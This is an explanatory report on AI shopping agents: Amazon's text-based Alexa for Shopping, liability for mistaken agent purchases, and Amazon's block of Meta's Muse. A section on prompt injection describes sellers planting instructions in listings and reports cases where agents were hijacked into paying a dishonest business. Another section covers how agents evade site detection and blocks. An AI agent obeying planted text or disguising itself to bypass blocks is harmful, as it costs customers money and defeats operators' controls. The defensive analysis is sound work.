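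Comparing the agents with people did not solve the problem. GPT-5's choice matched the most popular car in the replies on Reddit, a discussion site, 6.8% of the time, and matched any car mentioned there 24.8% of the time. These low rates don't necessarily mean GPT-5 chose badly, because the Reddit users may have weighed price and space differently, or given bad advice themselves. When the researchers showed six models a community suggestion beside the model's own pick, the models consistently preferred the community's car in only 1.9% to 6.5% of cases, but a model's preference for its own pick is also weak evidence that the pick was good.

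Each study therefore uses the measure its design allows. The simulated market rewards the cheapest purchase that fits, which would be a poor rule for choosing a gift. In *EComAgentBench* (2026), every task ends with one recommended product, and scripted customers reveal a hidden requirement only if the agent asks the matching question. Returns, complaints and repeat purchases would better show whether customers were happy, but the retailer holds those records.

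### Agents that know the customer

Most of the test agents had no information about the customer, whereas Alexa for Shopping can look up past orders. If a customer has bought the same dog food six times, a rival brand's position on the page hardly matters. When the customer is buying a gift, though, past orders could lead the agent to choose by the buyer's tastes instead of the recipient's.

Stored information about a user can strongly affect what an AI model selects. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) tested six models with the same election questions and search results, changing only a short note about the user. A note that the user preferred a particular publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources. The test covered news sources, but a note that a customer likes a certain brand could plausibly affect product choices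 in the same way. That would help if the customer still preferred the brand, but it could lead to poor choices if the note was based on one old purchase.

An agent also has to decide what to do when what customers say they want conflicts with what they usually buy, as when someone wants less sugar but keeps ordering the same biscuits. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compared agents that predict people's choices from written preferences with agents that use past behaviour. When the two led to different predictions, Claude-based agents given both were more likely than GPT-based ones to follow the written preference. The same customer could get different products depending on which model the agent uses.

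### Tests of Amazon's own assistant

There is little independent evidence on how well Rufus and Alexa for Shopping choose products. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), people used Rufus to shop for items such as a monitor and a wedding outfit, but the study tested whether AI could simulate their behaviour and did not assess Rufus's recommendations.

Two trade blogs describe comparisons between Alexa for Shopping and Amazon's ordinary search. According to EcomCrew's *Amazon’s AI Recommends Products Your Search Rank Can’t Reach*, researchers asked the assistant questions such as "what is the best queen mattress?" and got substantially different products than a search for "queen mattress" returned. Nexscope's *Amazon Alexa for Shopping* adds that the assistant picked products from outside the top ten search results more often in clothing than in home goods, beauty or health. Both blogs are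 aimed at sellers and report the data second-hand. Neither comparison shows whether the assistant's picks were better or worse for buyers.

There seems to be no published audit of whether the assistant's picks cost more than equally good alternatives, or whether it favours Amazon's own brands. In the mock-shop study, none of the three models ever chose the Amazon Basics stapler, which is weak evidence that general-purpose models don't inherently favour Amazon's products. An agent that Amazon has built and tuned might still favour them, and the paid placements in Amazon's assistant could also affect its picks.

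Testing the underlying models would not show how well Amazon's text service chooses products. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) sent 117 real shopping questions to the ChatGPT and Gemini websites and, moments later, to the APIs that developers use. For the same question, the sources cited by the website and the API overlapped by only 12.0% for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Gemini. The recommended products also often changed when a question was repeated. An audit of Amazon's text service would therefore need to use real customer accounts, send each request several times, and compare the products and prices with those on Amazon.com at the same moment.

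## What can go wrong when an agent buys by text, and who bears the loss?

A customer who receives the wrong product can usually return it, and US card law limits what a customer loses when a stranger makes the purchase. Customers have less protection when the agent carries out something they once agreed to, such as an old auto-buy. No US court appears to have ruled on a mistaken purchase by an AI shopping agent, so the answers have to come from older rules on payment cards, online contracts and purchases by children.

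### A misunderstood request

People leave details out of text messages. "Two paper towels" could mean two rolls or two packs of twelve, so the agent has to guess or ask. Amazon's *Alexa Terms of Use* (2026) warns that Alexa may make mistakes, including by "taking an action different from what you requested".

Amazon has not published an error rate for text orders. The *CARTBench* shopping tests are only a rough guide to that rate, because many of the failures were unsupported claims about a product, which may not lead to a bad purchase.

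A confirmation message is the best safeguard, provided it gives the size and quantity as well as the product and price. It only works if the customer reads it, and people skim texts. Customers can normally cancel an Amazon order before it ships, but an order for 30-minute delivery leaves little time to notice a mistake.

### A forgotten auto-buy

Suppose a customer sets an auto-buy for headphones at $150, then gets a pair as a birthday present. Six weeks later the price falls to $150, and the agent buys the headphones as instructed, though the customer no longer wants them.

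There seem to be no figures on how often this happens. In a 2025 YouGov survey cited by Digital Commerce 360, only 4% of people said they would trust an AI shopping assistant to complete a purchase they hadn't reviewed. Auto-buy customers have skipped that review, so it makes sense for them to check their open instructions occasionally and cancel any they no longer need. Customers can also ask Alexa for Shopping about a puzzling charge in the app.

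### Someone else texts from the customer's number

If the text service recognises customers by their phone numbers, anyone holding an unlocked phone may be able to shop as its owner. Alexa allows purchases by default. Amazon lets customers require a spoken code for voice purchases or turn voice purchasing off. By default, it also asks for approval when a child buys something through a children's Alexa feature. Amazon does not explicitly mention an equivalent code for texts, so a screen lock is the main protection against a curious child or a thief.

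A criminal can also take over the number without touching the phone. In a SIM swap, the criminal persuades the mobile carrier to move the number to a SIM card they control. The owner's phone loses service, and texts from the criminal's phone now come from the owner's number. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 982 complaints about SIM swaps in 2024, with reported losses of about $26 million. Those cases involved all kinds of accounts and predate Amazon's new text service.

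Text shopping probably adds little to the danger of a stolen phone number. A thief has little use for goods sent to the victim's address, but could profit from buying digital goods or changing the delivery address. Amazon has not said whether the text service asks for extra proof of identity in those cases. The greater danger is that the thief also receives login codes for the victim's email and bank accounts. A PIN or number lock from the carrier makes a number harder to steal, and a passkey, which ties a login to a device instead of a phone number, limits what a thief can do afterwards.

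### Fake messages from "Alexa Shopping"

Amazon invites customers to the new service by text, which gives scammers a message to copy. Customers who get used to texts about orders and refunds may be less suspicious of fake ones.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, has warned about texts that offer a full refund on an Amazon purchase without a return. The link in the text leads to a site that steals money or personal information. The FTC advises people to check their orders through Amazon's own app or website and to forward the text to 7726, the carriers' number for reporting spam.

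In fraud reports for 2025, scammers made contact by text more often than by any other method, according to the FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026). Most people who report these texts probably never pay. The FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026) shows that only 7% of reports involving a loss began with a text. Losses to text scams still came to $639 million, according to Security Boulevard's *U.S. Consumers Lost $2.1 Billion in Social Media Scams in 2025* (2026). That is 36% more than the $470 million reported for 2024 in the FTC's *Top text scams of 2024* (2025), even though the agency collected no reports during the 2025 government shutdown.

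It is harder to find out how much of this involves Amazon. In 2025, people reported losing nearly $1 billion to scammers posing as businesses, with the largest losses going to those posing as banks, according to the FTC. The latest count for Amazon alone appears to be from 2023, when the FTC received nearly 34,000 reports, according to BGR's *Amazon Issued A Warning To Millions Of Customers*. Phone calls used to be more common than texts. In the year to June 2021, about 70% of reports of Amazon impersonation involved a call and 15% a text, according to the FTC's *Amazon tops list of impersonated businesses* (2021). No one seems to have published figures on fake "Alexa Shopping" messages.

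### Amazon's tool for checking messages

In September 2026, Amazon gave Alexa for Shopping a way to check whether a text, email or call really came from the company. The customer describes who sent the message, when it arrived and what it contained. The tool compares those details with Amazon's record of sent messages, then reports that the message is from Amazon, that it doesn't appear to be, or that the check is inconclusive. Amazon says about 360,000 customers a year contact it to ask whether a message is really from the company.

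An ordinary spam filter looks for suspicious links and wording, so a well-written fake can get past it. Checking Amazon's records can still expose the fake, because the message won't be there.

However, the tool depends on the customer's description, and Amazon says the tool confirms a message only when it is completely certain. Some genuine messages will therefore come back as unverified, especially if the customer gets the time or wording wrong. In *What to Know About Amazon's New Scam Detection Tool*, AARP, a US organisation for older people, describes trying the tool with an email it had made up. The tool replied firmly that the email was a scam. One test with an invented email can't show how often the tool fails to recognise a real message.

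To check whether a text thread is real, customers should ask in the Amazon app rather than in the thread, since a scammer running a fake thread would say it is real. AARP also points to the Message Center in a customer's Amazon account, which lists the messages Amazon has sent. Neither check helps if a thief is using the customer's phone, because the messages from Amazon in that thread are genuine.

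### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text planted in a web page or message that an AI agent wrongly treats as an instruction. It works because a language model processes the customer's request and the product information as one stream of text, and can't always distinguish the two. A dishonest seller might plant such text in a listing, a review or a page on another site.

The harm depends on what the agent can do. An agent that only recommends products might praise a poor one, and an agent that can pay might also buy it. Amazon can remove bad listings from its own store, but Alexa for Shopping also gathers information from the wider web, where Amazon has no such control.

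*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The competition covered agents that use software tools, write code or operate a computer, so the rates may be different for shopping by text. Newer models have come out since.

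Even 0.5% is high if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts would succeed is:

1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 39%

A model that resists one trick will often resist similar ones, so real attempts are not independent. The figure also doesn't mean that 39% of shoppers would be affected, because most will never come across a planted instruction. Nobody appears to have measured how common these instructions are in online shops.

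Bansal and colleagues ran a more direct test in their simulated market, where a dishonest business used prompt injection. Customer agents running GPT-4o sent all their payments to that business, while agents running Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attempt. The model can therefore matter a great deal, and a customer who texts "Alexa Shopping" can't choose it.

Developers can limit the damage by enforcing some rules in ordinary software. The software could require fresh approval before the agent sends goods to a new address or spends more than a set amount, whatever the language model has read. Confirmations are also safer if ordinary software fills in the product, price and address from the actual order, since planted text could mislead a model that writes the confirmation. These measures protect the payment, but a customer can still approve an accurate description of a product that the agent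 should never have recommended.

The potential losses may be greater when an agent signs in to many sites. According to Reuters, Amazon blocked Muse partly out of concern that it appeared to store customers' login details.

### What Amazon keeps

Amazon records and keeps what customers type to Alexa, their shopping lists and their shopping history. It uses this information to provide, personalise and improve its services, and trains its models partly on material from customers' use of those services. It may also store Alexa usage data outside the country where the customer lives.

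The store and Alexa devices share information, as Digital Commerce 360's *Amazon launches AI agent Alexa for Shopping* (2026) also describes, and this can be awkward in a shared home. If the household uses one profile, a text about a sister's birthday present might influence what Alexa suggests on the kitchen Echo Show.

Customers can look through their conversations on the Review Alexa History page, which Amazon says includes shopping conversations. Amazon's terms mention deleting voice recordings but are less clear about typed messages. It is also unclear whether deleting a conversation removes details Alexa saved from it, such as a food allergy. A customer who wants those details removed may also need to ask Alexa for Shopping what it has saved and correct the answer. Deleting the thread from the phone removes only the phone's copy, and Amazon keeps order records separately.

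Shoppers have some reason to be cautious about relying on Amazon to delete their data. In 2023, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle US government allegations that it had kept children's Alexa voice recordings for too long and had not removed the written transcripts from all its databases when parents asked.

### Consent to marketing texts

Rijo pointed out that customers who join the waitlist for text shopping also sign up for Amazon's offers by text. Under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, the main federal law here, a company needs a person's written consent before it sends marketing texts with an automatic dialling system, and it can't make that consent a condition of buying something. Joining a waitlist is not obviously a purchase, so Amazon may be free to require people to accept marketing texts when they join. No court appears to have ruled on this for a similar service.

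The consent rule has also become narrower. In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that an automatic dialling system must use a random or sequential number generator, so a company that texts a list of its own customers may not be using such a system. The separate Do Not Call rules allow people to sue for $500 per unlawful message, or up to $1,500 if the company broke the rules knowingly. But those rules make an exception for a company's recent customers until they ask it to stop, and federal trial courts have disagreed about whether the right to sue covers texts.

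A reply to a customer's own question is usually not marketing. A reply that included a paid recommendation would be harder to classify, and no court seems to have considered such a reply from a shopping agent. Customers can normally end marketing texts by replying STOP. Amazon's *Alexa Reminders SMS Terms and Conditions*, which cover a different service, use the same opt-out. Before replying STOP, a customer of the new service may want to check whether it would end the shopping thread as well as the advertisements.

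### The rules on who pays

These rules won't matter in most disputes, because Amazon accepts returns of most items within 30 days of delivery. Groceries are a common exception, though Amazon sometimes refunds them without a return. When the agent buys from another shop through Buy For Me, that shop's returns policy applies.

If a return doesn't solve the problem, the customer's rights depend partly on the type of card. The Truth in Lending Act covers credit cards, and the Electronic Fund Transfer Act covers debit cards.

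| Situation | Credit card | Debit card |
|---|---|---|
| Someone makes a purchase without permission | The customer owes at most $50 | The customer owes at most $50 after reporting a lost or stolen card within two business days of noticing, and up to $500 after that |
| The wrong goods arrive | The customer can dispute the charge as a billing error | Federal law gives no similar right, though the bank or card network may help |
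| Time limit for a dispute | 60 days after the card issuer sends the first statement showing the charge | 60 days after the bank sends the statement; the customer may bear all later losses that a report would have prevented |
| During the investigation | The customer can withhold the disputed amount | The bank has ten business days, and can usually take longer only if it returns the money provisionally |

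Many banks promise customers more than this, often with no liability at all for fraud. Credit card rules still protect people shopping by text better, because they cover wrong goods and let the customer keep the money during the dispute.

State law covers some mistakes too. Every state except New York has adopted the 1999 Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which calls software that acts without a person reviewing each step an "electronic agent". If a customer types 20 instead of 2 and the seller's software offers no chance to prevent or correct the error, the customer can cancel the purchase by reporting the mistake promptly, following reasonable instructions to return the goods and not using them. A company can't remove this right in its terms.

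A clear confirmation message would probably count as a chance to correct the error, so a customer who replied "yes" to "20 packs, $380" would lose this right. The Act also covers only errors the person makes. If the customer typed 2 and the agent ordered 20, ordinary contract law decides whether the customer agreed to buy 20.

The rule is also written for cases where the software belongs to the other party. Alexa for Shopping is Amazon's electronic agent, but Muse acts for the customer. A customer whose own agent placed a mistaken order on a shop's website would find it harder to use the rule against the shop.

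### Three cases

Suppose a customer asks for grain-free dog food and the agent orders a bag that contains wheat. The simplest solution is to return it. If Amazon refused a refund, a customer who had paid by credit card could argue that the bag was not what the two sides had agreed on. That argument may be weaker if the agent named the exact product and the customer approved it, because Amazon could say it delivered what the customer ordered. The customer could reply that the agent had presented the bag as grain-free. No court appears to have decided whether the original request or the later approval matters more.

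The loss could also be larger than the price. If the dog became ill, the customer might want Amazon to pay the vet. Amazon limits its total liability for claims about Alexa to $50, unless the law requires otherwise. It is uncertain whether a court would enforce that limit for a purchase that Amazon's own agent recommended and placed. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia, Canada, held Air Canada responsible for wrong information from its website chatbot, but that decision does not bind US courts.

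The customer who forgot about the headphones authorised the auto-buy, so the rules on unauthorised charges are unlikely to help. The customer has to return the headphones and bears any loss if that isn't possible.

The customer has a stronger case if the agent went beyond the instruction, for example by buying after the customer cancelled it or paying more than the target. Percentage targets could cause disputes because Amazon's feature list doesn't specify which price the percentage applies to. A court would have to decide what the customer had authorised, and none seems to have considered that question.

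If a thief buys things with a stolen phone, the purchases are unauthorised, so a credit card customer owes no more than $50 and often nothing. It is less clear which limit applies to a debit card. The two-day reporting deadline applies only if the customer has lost a card, code or "other means of access" to the bank account, and no court appears to have decided whether a phone linked to a shopping agent counts as one. The customer should assume that it does and contact the bank immediately, then the carrier and Amazon.

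Under card network rules, the merchant, not the bank, usually bears the loss from a fraudulent online purchase unless the merchant has used an approved extra identity check. Amazon would therefore often pay for a thief's orders, which gives it a good reason to ask for more than a text from a familiar number.

The case is harder when a family member is holding the phone. If a parent lets a teenager order groceries by text, the bank may treat the teenager's other purchases as authorised too. Accidental purchases by a younger child are different. In 2016, a federal court held that Amazon had broken consumer-protection law by charging parents, without their informed consent, for purchases their children made inside apps. Amazon later offered refunds on more than $70 million of charges. A parent could use that ruling to argue that a message from the family's phone is not enough to prove consent,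 but no court appears to have applied it to a text conversation with an AI agent.

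## Why did Amazon block Muse, and how did Meta answer?

Amazon accused Muse of browsing its store without identifying itself, entering customers' accounts without Amazon's agreement, storing their login details and giving them a worse way to shop. Meta has directly addressed only the login details, which it did when it launched Muse, before the block. In late November, Fortune reported that the two companies were negotiating Muse's return.

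### How Muse shops

Muse's browser runs on the user's virtual machine in Meta's cloud, and the user can watch it work, according to Axios. If someone asks Muse to find a pushchair on Amazon, a computer in Meta's cloud requests each page, while the user's phone only displays the conversation. Perplexity's Comet is a browser that people install on their own computers, so the court rulings on Comet may not apply to Muse.

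The user can sign in to a shop by typing a password into Muse's browser. Meta keeps the password in secure storage, so Muse can use it without seeing it. At launch, Meta also promised support for the password manager 1Password, which would let Muse use logins people had already saved. A shop normally keeps a customer signed in by storing a small file, called a cookie, in the browser. Muse's browser would hold that cookie on the virtual machine, so Muse could presumably return to the account later without a new login.

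A second program, the Sentinel, controls what leaves the virtual machine. Muse proposes an action, and the Sentinel allows it, blocks it or asks the user. Users can let Muse read from a service without letting it change anything there, and they can limit a permission to one task, one transaction or a set period. Meta says Muse asks the user for approval before buying anything. The approval request goes directly to the user instead of through the language model, which makes it harder to tamper with through text planted on a web page.

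Meta executives told Axios that they did not want Muse to ask permission for every small step, because people who see too many requests approve them without thinking. So Muse can continue with lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised. Reading a page of past orders may be one of these tasks, though Meta's launch announcement isn't that detailed.

Muse can pay through Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe, which creates a card number for a single purchase. Link also covers eligible purchases against loss, damage and price drops. Muse seems to have other ways to pay. An independent inspection of its client code (the part that runs on the user's side) found three checkout paths, according to PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp*. It is unclear which of them Muse used on Amazon, where most customers already have a card on file. If Muse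 charged that card, the customer would not have had the protection of a single-use number, and Link's cover might not have applied.

Meta's policy forbids it from looking inside a user's virtual machine, but David Singleton, a vice president of engineering at Meta, told Wired that it was technically possible, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026). If someone has used Muse on Amazon, the machine might hold a password, a delivery address and years of past orders. Meta says it doesn't share conversations or data on the machine with its advertising systems, but it can use people's requests to its AI models unless they opt out. Meta also planned to release a "Confidential VM" by the end of 2026 that it could not open, because only the user would hold the key.

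### From launch to block

Amazon says Meta never told it that Muse would use its store. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse agent from shopping on users’ behalf* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that people downloaded the app more than 730,000 times within five days of its launch on 8 September, and that by 18 September it had overtaken ChatGPT as the most popular free app in Apple's App Store. Downloads don't show how many people used Muse to shop, and neither company appears to have published how many purchases Muse has made on Amazon.

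Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon.com from Muse altogether, and Meta declined. Amazon began blocking the agent on the evening of Sunday 20 September, and Bishop broke the story for GeekWire that night. People who had sent Muse to Amazon saw a popup that read "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". The popup also said that Amazon's customers had agreed to those conditions.

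In the popup, Amazon relied on its contract with the customer because it has no obvious contract with Meta about Muse. Customers could therefore be the ones breaking the terms when they send an agent. Amazon does not appear to have threatened to close anyone's account over Muse, but Axios notes that Resy, a restaurant-booking service, has warned it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents.

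Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson told Bloomberg that apps that buy from other businesses for customers should be open about what they are doing and respect a business's decision not to take part. She compared Muse to food delivery apps, which work with restaurants, and to online travel agencies, which work with airlines.

The comparison with delivery apps only partly supports Amazon. Several US delivery apps used to list restaurants without asking them, and in 2020 California passed a law requiring apps to get the restaurant's agreement first. The law supports Amazon's view that a business should have a say, but the need for it suggests that the rule was not obvious to everyone beforehand. Muse also works differently from a delivery app, which lists a restaurant's menu on its own platform. Muse signs in to the customer's existing Amazon account, so its defenders could compare it to a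 personal assistant who borrows the customer's login.

Constantin points out that Meta and Amazon were already business partners. Since late 2023, for example, an agreement between the two companies has let US shoppers link their Facebook or Instagram accounts to Amazon and buy products from Amazon's adverts without leaving Meta's apps.

### Amazon's charges and Meta's replies

Meta did not answer questions from Bloomberg, Business Insider or GeekWire after the block. The replies in this table come from its launch announcement, which Meta wrote before Amazon made its accusations public.

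| Amazon's charge | Meta's reply |
|---|---|
| Muse does not identify itself as an agent while browsing | None reported |
| Meta never told Amazon that Muse would use the store | None reported |
| Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details | The details go into secure storage, and Muse can use them without seeing them |
| Muse collects data from customers' accounts | Users decide what Muse can access, and Meta's advertising systems don't receive the data |
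| Muse bypasses Amazon's personalised pages and shows products that ignore the customer's history | None reported |

**Hidden identity.** Amazon's terms require an agent to identify itself with a short piece of text in its HTTP requests, the messages a browser sends to fetch pages. In its complaint against Perplexity, which the technology blog Educated Guesswork quotes, Amazon argued that agents working inside password-protected accounts create risks for customers, and that to manage those risks it needs to know which visitors are agents.

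Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves is reasonable in itself. If a bug made an agent order the wrong things, Amazon could stop that agent's orders without disturbing anyone else. But Amazon lets no outside agent buy from its store without permission, so an agent that identifies itself is easy to block. Amazon had also asked Meta to remove the store from Muse, so identifying itself would probably not have been enough to keep Muse in the store.

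Anyone who runs a website could test this charge fairly easily by sending Muse to the site and checking the server's log to see how the browser identified itself. The news reports on the block rely on Amazon's word instead.

**No notice or consent.** Only the two companies know what they told each other before the launch. Meta's refusal to remove Amazon is better established, because Amazon has described it and Meta has not disputed it. Meta could argue that the customer's consent is enough, since the account, money and past orders belong to the customer. Amazon would reply that it owns the servers and the store. Courts have to settle that disagreement, which is the central issue in the lawsuit against Perplexity.

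Amazon says Muse appears to store customers' login details, and Meta says they go into storage that Muse can't read. These accounts are compatible, because Meta uses "Muse" to mean the language model and the software around it, whereas Amazon is worried about the whole service. Meta's design does protect against a malicious web page tricking the model into revealing a password, but the customer's Amazon password still ends up on a machine in Meta's cloud.

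Outsiders can't inspect that storage, and the study of Muse's client code could show only how the app behaves on the user's side. Singleton's admission is better evidence because it was against Meta's interest, but it concerns only what Meta could do. There is no public evidence that Meta employees have looked at anyone's Amazon account.

If a customer prompts it to, Muse can open their account pages and purchase history. Deutscher cites GeekWire's report that, to Amazon, this "amounts to an undisclosed third party moving through customer accounts". Business Insider reported that Amazon also accused Muse of scraping, which normally means copying data from web pages in bulk. An agent has to read a page to act on it, so the charge is much more serious if Muse keeps or reuses what it reads than if it only checks an old order for a shoe size. It isn't clear from the reported statements which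 Muse did.

Amazon's weakest charge is that Muse makes shopping worse. An agent that ignores a customer's history may pick worse products, but Amazon also objects to Muse reading that history. Amazon has not released a comparison of Muse's choices with those of Alexa for Shopping, and the reported statements don't mention any customer who lost money or data because of Muse. Amazon may still be right to act before anyone does, particularly since Muse was gaining users so quickly.

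### The talks since the block

By late November, Amazon and Meta were discussing a deal that would let Muse shop on Amazon again, people familiar with the talks told Fortune (Herrera, 2026, *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade*). They described several rounds of negotiation and said any agreement would need approval from both Jassy and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, according to *Amazon and Meta in Talks to Let Muse Shop Again* (Faisal, 2026). Both companies declined to comment.

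The main open questions were how Muse would present Amazon's search results and how advertising would work. Amazon's executives worried that an outside agent could take customers past the sponsored listings that earn Amazon money. They also did not want Muse to become the place where people start shopping. Muse carried no advertising at launch, but Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios that Meta was exploring ways to earn money from commerce.

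Amazon seems to have had both security reasons and other reasons for blocking Muse, and the security reasons alone might not have kept Muse out for long. Meta could quickly add an identifying label to Muse's requests, and a formal connection between the companies could let Muse place orders without handling Amazon passwords. The talks are some evidence that security was only a pretext, because neither of the reported sticking points is about passwords or hidden agents. But negotiators get stuck on whatever is hardest to settle, and the security problems may have been easier.

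An agreement could also influence how other large retailers treat outside agents, according to The News International's *Meta's Muse shopping bot could get Amazon access back* (2026). As of early December, no deal or lawsuit between Amazon and Meta appears to have been reported.

### Detecting an agent that looks like a browser

Every request a browser sends includes a line, called the user agent, that identifies the browser. Any software can send the same line as Google's Chrome, so website operators have to look for other clues to find hidden agents.

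- **Network address.** Each request comes from a numbered internet address, and public registers show which company controls it. Most shoppers connect through a home or mobile provider. A request from a data centre stands out.
- **Browser details.** A script on the page can check the screen size, fonts and graphics hardware. A browser on a virtual machine may have no real graphics card, and thousands of copies may look identical.
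- **Behaviour.** People scroll unevenly, hesitate and move the mouse in curves. An agent may click the exact centre of a button, or pause for the same few seconds before each step while the model works out what to do.
- **Account patterns.** A customer who has always signed in from Ohio may suddenly appear in a data centre in another state. If thousands of customers do this in the same week, the website can infer that they are using the same service.

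Each clue also flags some innocent people. Someone using a VPN, a service that routes a connection through another computer, may appear to be in a data centre, and someone with a disability may use software that clicks very precisely. Sites therefore combine several clues.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose Muse makes 1,000 of every million visits to a shop, and one clue flags 95% of Muse's visits but also 1% of everyone else's. The shop would flag 950 visits by Muse and 9,990 by other customers, so Muse would account for only:

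950 / (950 + 9,990) ≈ 9%

Blocking on that clue alone would turn away about ten people for every agent. If the shop blocked only visits that a second, equally accurate clue also flagged, and the two clues were independent, it would block about 902 of Muse's visits and 100 others. Muse's share of the blocked visits would rise to 90%. Real clues overlap, so the improvement would be smaller.

Muse was probably easier to detect than Comet. Comet's requests come from each user's own connection, while Muse's browsers run on Meta's infrastructure. Many customers' Muse sessions would therefore reach Amazon from IP addresses linked to Meta, unless Meta routed them through other networks. Amazon has not publicly explained how it recognised Muse, and doing so would make later agents harder to detect.

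A shop that suspects a visitor is an agent can refuse to load the page, show a notice, as Amazon did, end the session or ask for a code that only the customer can receive. The agent's maker can then change the software and try again. In its complaint against Perplexity, Amazon alleges that Comet got around a block in August 2025 with an update released within a day.

Signed requests would identify agents more reliably than this guesswork. The agent's maker publishes a cryptographic key, and the agent signs each request with a matching secret key, so a website can confirm who sent it. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its requests this way since 2025. Signing would also protect Meta, because a criminal's bot could copy Muse's name but not its signature. However, signing works only if the agent's maker wants the site to recognise the agent, and Meta has little reason to want that while Amazon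 blocks every outside agent.

### Why robots.txt could not stop Muse

Amazon had tried a gentler method, robots.txt, on other AI companies' software. In this file, a website's owner lists automated programs by name and the parts of the site they should avoid. To ask OpenAI's training crawler, a program that automatically collects web pages, to avoid an entire site, the owner writes `User-agent: GPTBot` and `Disallow: /`.

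In August 2025, Amazon added six AI-related crawlers to its list, including ones from Meta, Google, Huawei and the French company Mistral, according to Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* (2025). Kaziukėnas, the e-commerce analyst, spotted the change. He thought Amazon was trying to stop AI companies from training models on its data, but that it was too late because the data was already in their training sets.

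Amazon had already banned GPTBot, and in November 2025 it also banned ChatGPT-User, which fetches live information when someone asks ChatGPT a question, and OAI-SearchBot, which supports OpenAI's search engine. The new bans went beyond training and could keep Amazon's current prices and listings out of ChatGPT's answers. Scot Wingo, who runs a company that helps brands sell through AI agents, told Modern Retail (2025) that Amazon "doesn't want to just be the back end of the internet".

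These bans depend on the other company's cooperation. eMarketer's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* points out that the file is not legally binding and that bots can ignore it. The file works reasonably well against established search crawlers, whose owners want good relations with websites.

Muse presents two further problems for robots.txt. The file's rules apply to programs by name, and a program that presents itself as an ordinary browser matches none of the names on Amazon's list. AI companies also dispute whether the rules should apply when a person has asked for a page. Meta tells website owners that its Meta-ExternalFetcher program may bypass robots.txt because it fetches links at a user's request. Meta could make the same argument for Muse.

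According to the headline of TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents. This is best treated as unconfirmed, because Hendrickson's reported statement names only Muse. But her principle would cover any agent that shops without permission, and Amazon has already asked some of both companies' crawlers to stay off its site, so blocking their shopping agents would fit its existing policy.

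### Does Amazon do the same to other shops?

Amazon's Buy For Me feature uses an agent to buy from other merchants' websites, and some of those merchants never agreed to it. Amazon began testing the feature in April 2025. Amazon says it covered 65,000 products at launch and more than 500,000 by that November.

Angie Chua, who runs the Californian stationery company Bobo Design Studio, told CNBC in January 2026 that Amazon had listed her products without her permission. She had chosen not to sell on Amazon, and discovered the listings when orders arrived from email addresses ending in "buyforme.amazon". Other merchants complained that Amazon had offered items that were out of stock or that they did not sell. The retailers who spoke to The Information had similar complaints, and Amazon responded by pointing to the opt-out.

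The charge of inconsistency is fair on notice and consent. Amazon objects that Meta sent an agent into its store without telling it, and these merchants say Amazon did the same to them. Hendrickson's comparison with delivery apps fits Buy For Me better than Muse, because Amazon, like the apps, displays another business's goods in its own store and passes on the orders.

The strongest point in Amazon's favour is that it says it removes merchants who ask to leave, whereas Meta refused to remove Amazon. But a merchant has to discover the listing before it can opt out, and a small shop may find out only from a puzzling order. Amazon, by contrast, has engineers who can identify and block an agent within days.

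Amazon's agent also appears to identify itself more openly. Merchants can see from the email addresses where an order came from, and ai.robots.txt, a public list of AI programs that visit websites, includes one named AmazonBuyForMe. A merchant could use that name to ask the agent to stay away, though this would again work only if Amazon cooperated.

Buy For Me is also less of a threat to customers' privacy than Muse was. Muse worked inside customers' Amazon accounts, where it could see past orders. Buy For Me gives the merchant the details needed for one purchase, and Amazon said at launch that it could not see a customer's other orders from that merchant.

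Amazon's listing of other merchants' products may intrude on them more than Muse intrudes on Amazon. Amazon decides how their goods appear in its app and which rival products appear beside them, while Muse doesn't run a shop filled with Amazon's products. If the price or description is wrong, the merchant may have to deal with the disappointed customer. Amazon says Meta should have asked first, and it could remove most of the inconsistency by asking merchants before it lists their products.

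## Can a retailer lawfully keep out an agent that its customer has chosen?

A US retailer can generally block an outside agent from its website, even when the customer chose the agent. Getting a court to order the agent's maker to stop is harder. Amazon won such an order against Perplexity in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit cancelled it on 4 August. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, wrote that shoppers who use Comet, Perplexity's browser, enter Amazon's computers themselves, so Perplexity had probably not broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law.

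The dispute raises three legal questions, and the ruling deals with only one of them.

| Question | Law that applies | Position after the August ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent's maker break the anti-hacking law? | CFAA and California's equivalent | Probably not, if the agent works as the court understood Comet to work |
| Does the customer break the Conditions of Use? | Contract law | Undecided |
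| May the retailer block the agent by technical means? | Mainly competition law | Undecided, but nothing in the ruling makes Amazon let Comet in |

### How Comet shops on Amazon

Comet runs on the customer's own computer and has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. Suppose a customer who is signed in to Amazon asks the Assistant for a 12-pack of paper towels.

1. The browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it, as any browser would.
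2. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page, or copies its code, and sends this to Perplexity's servers in encrypted form.
3. A language model on those servers works out the next step and sends back an instruction, such as which product to click.
4. The browser follows the instruction, which sends a new request to Amazon from the customer's computer.

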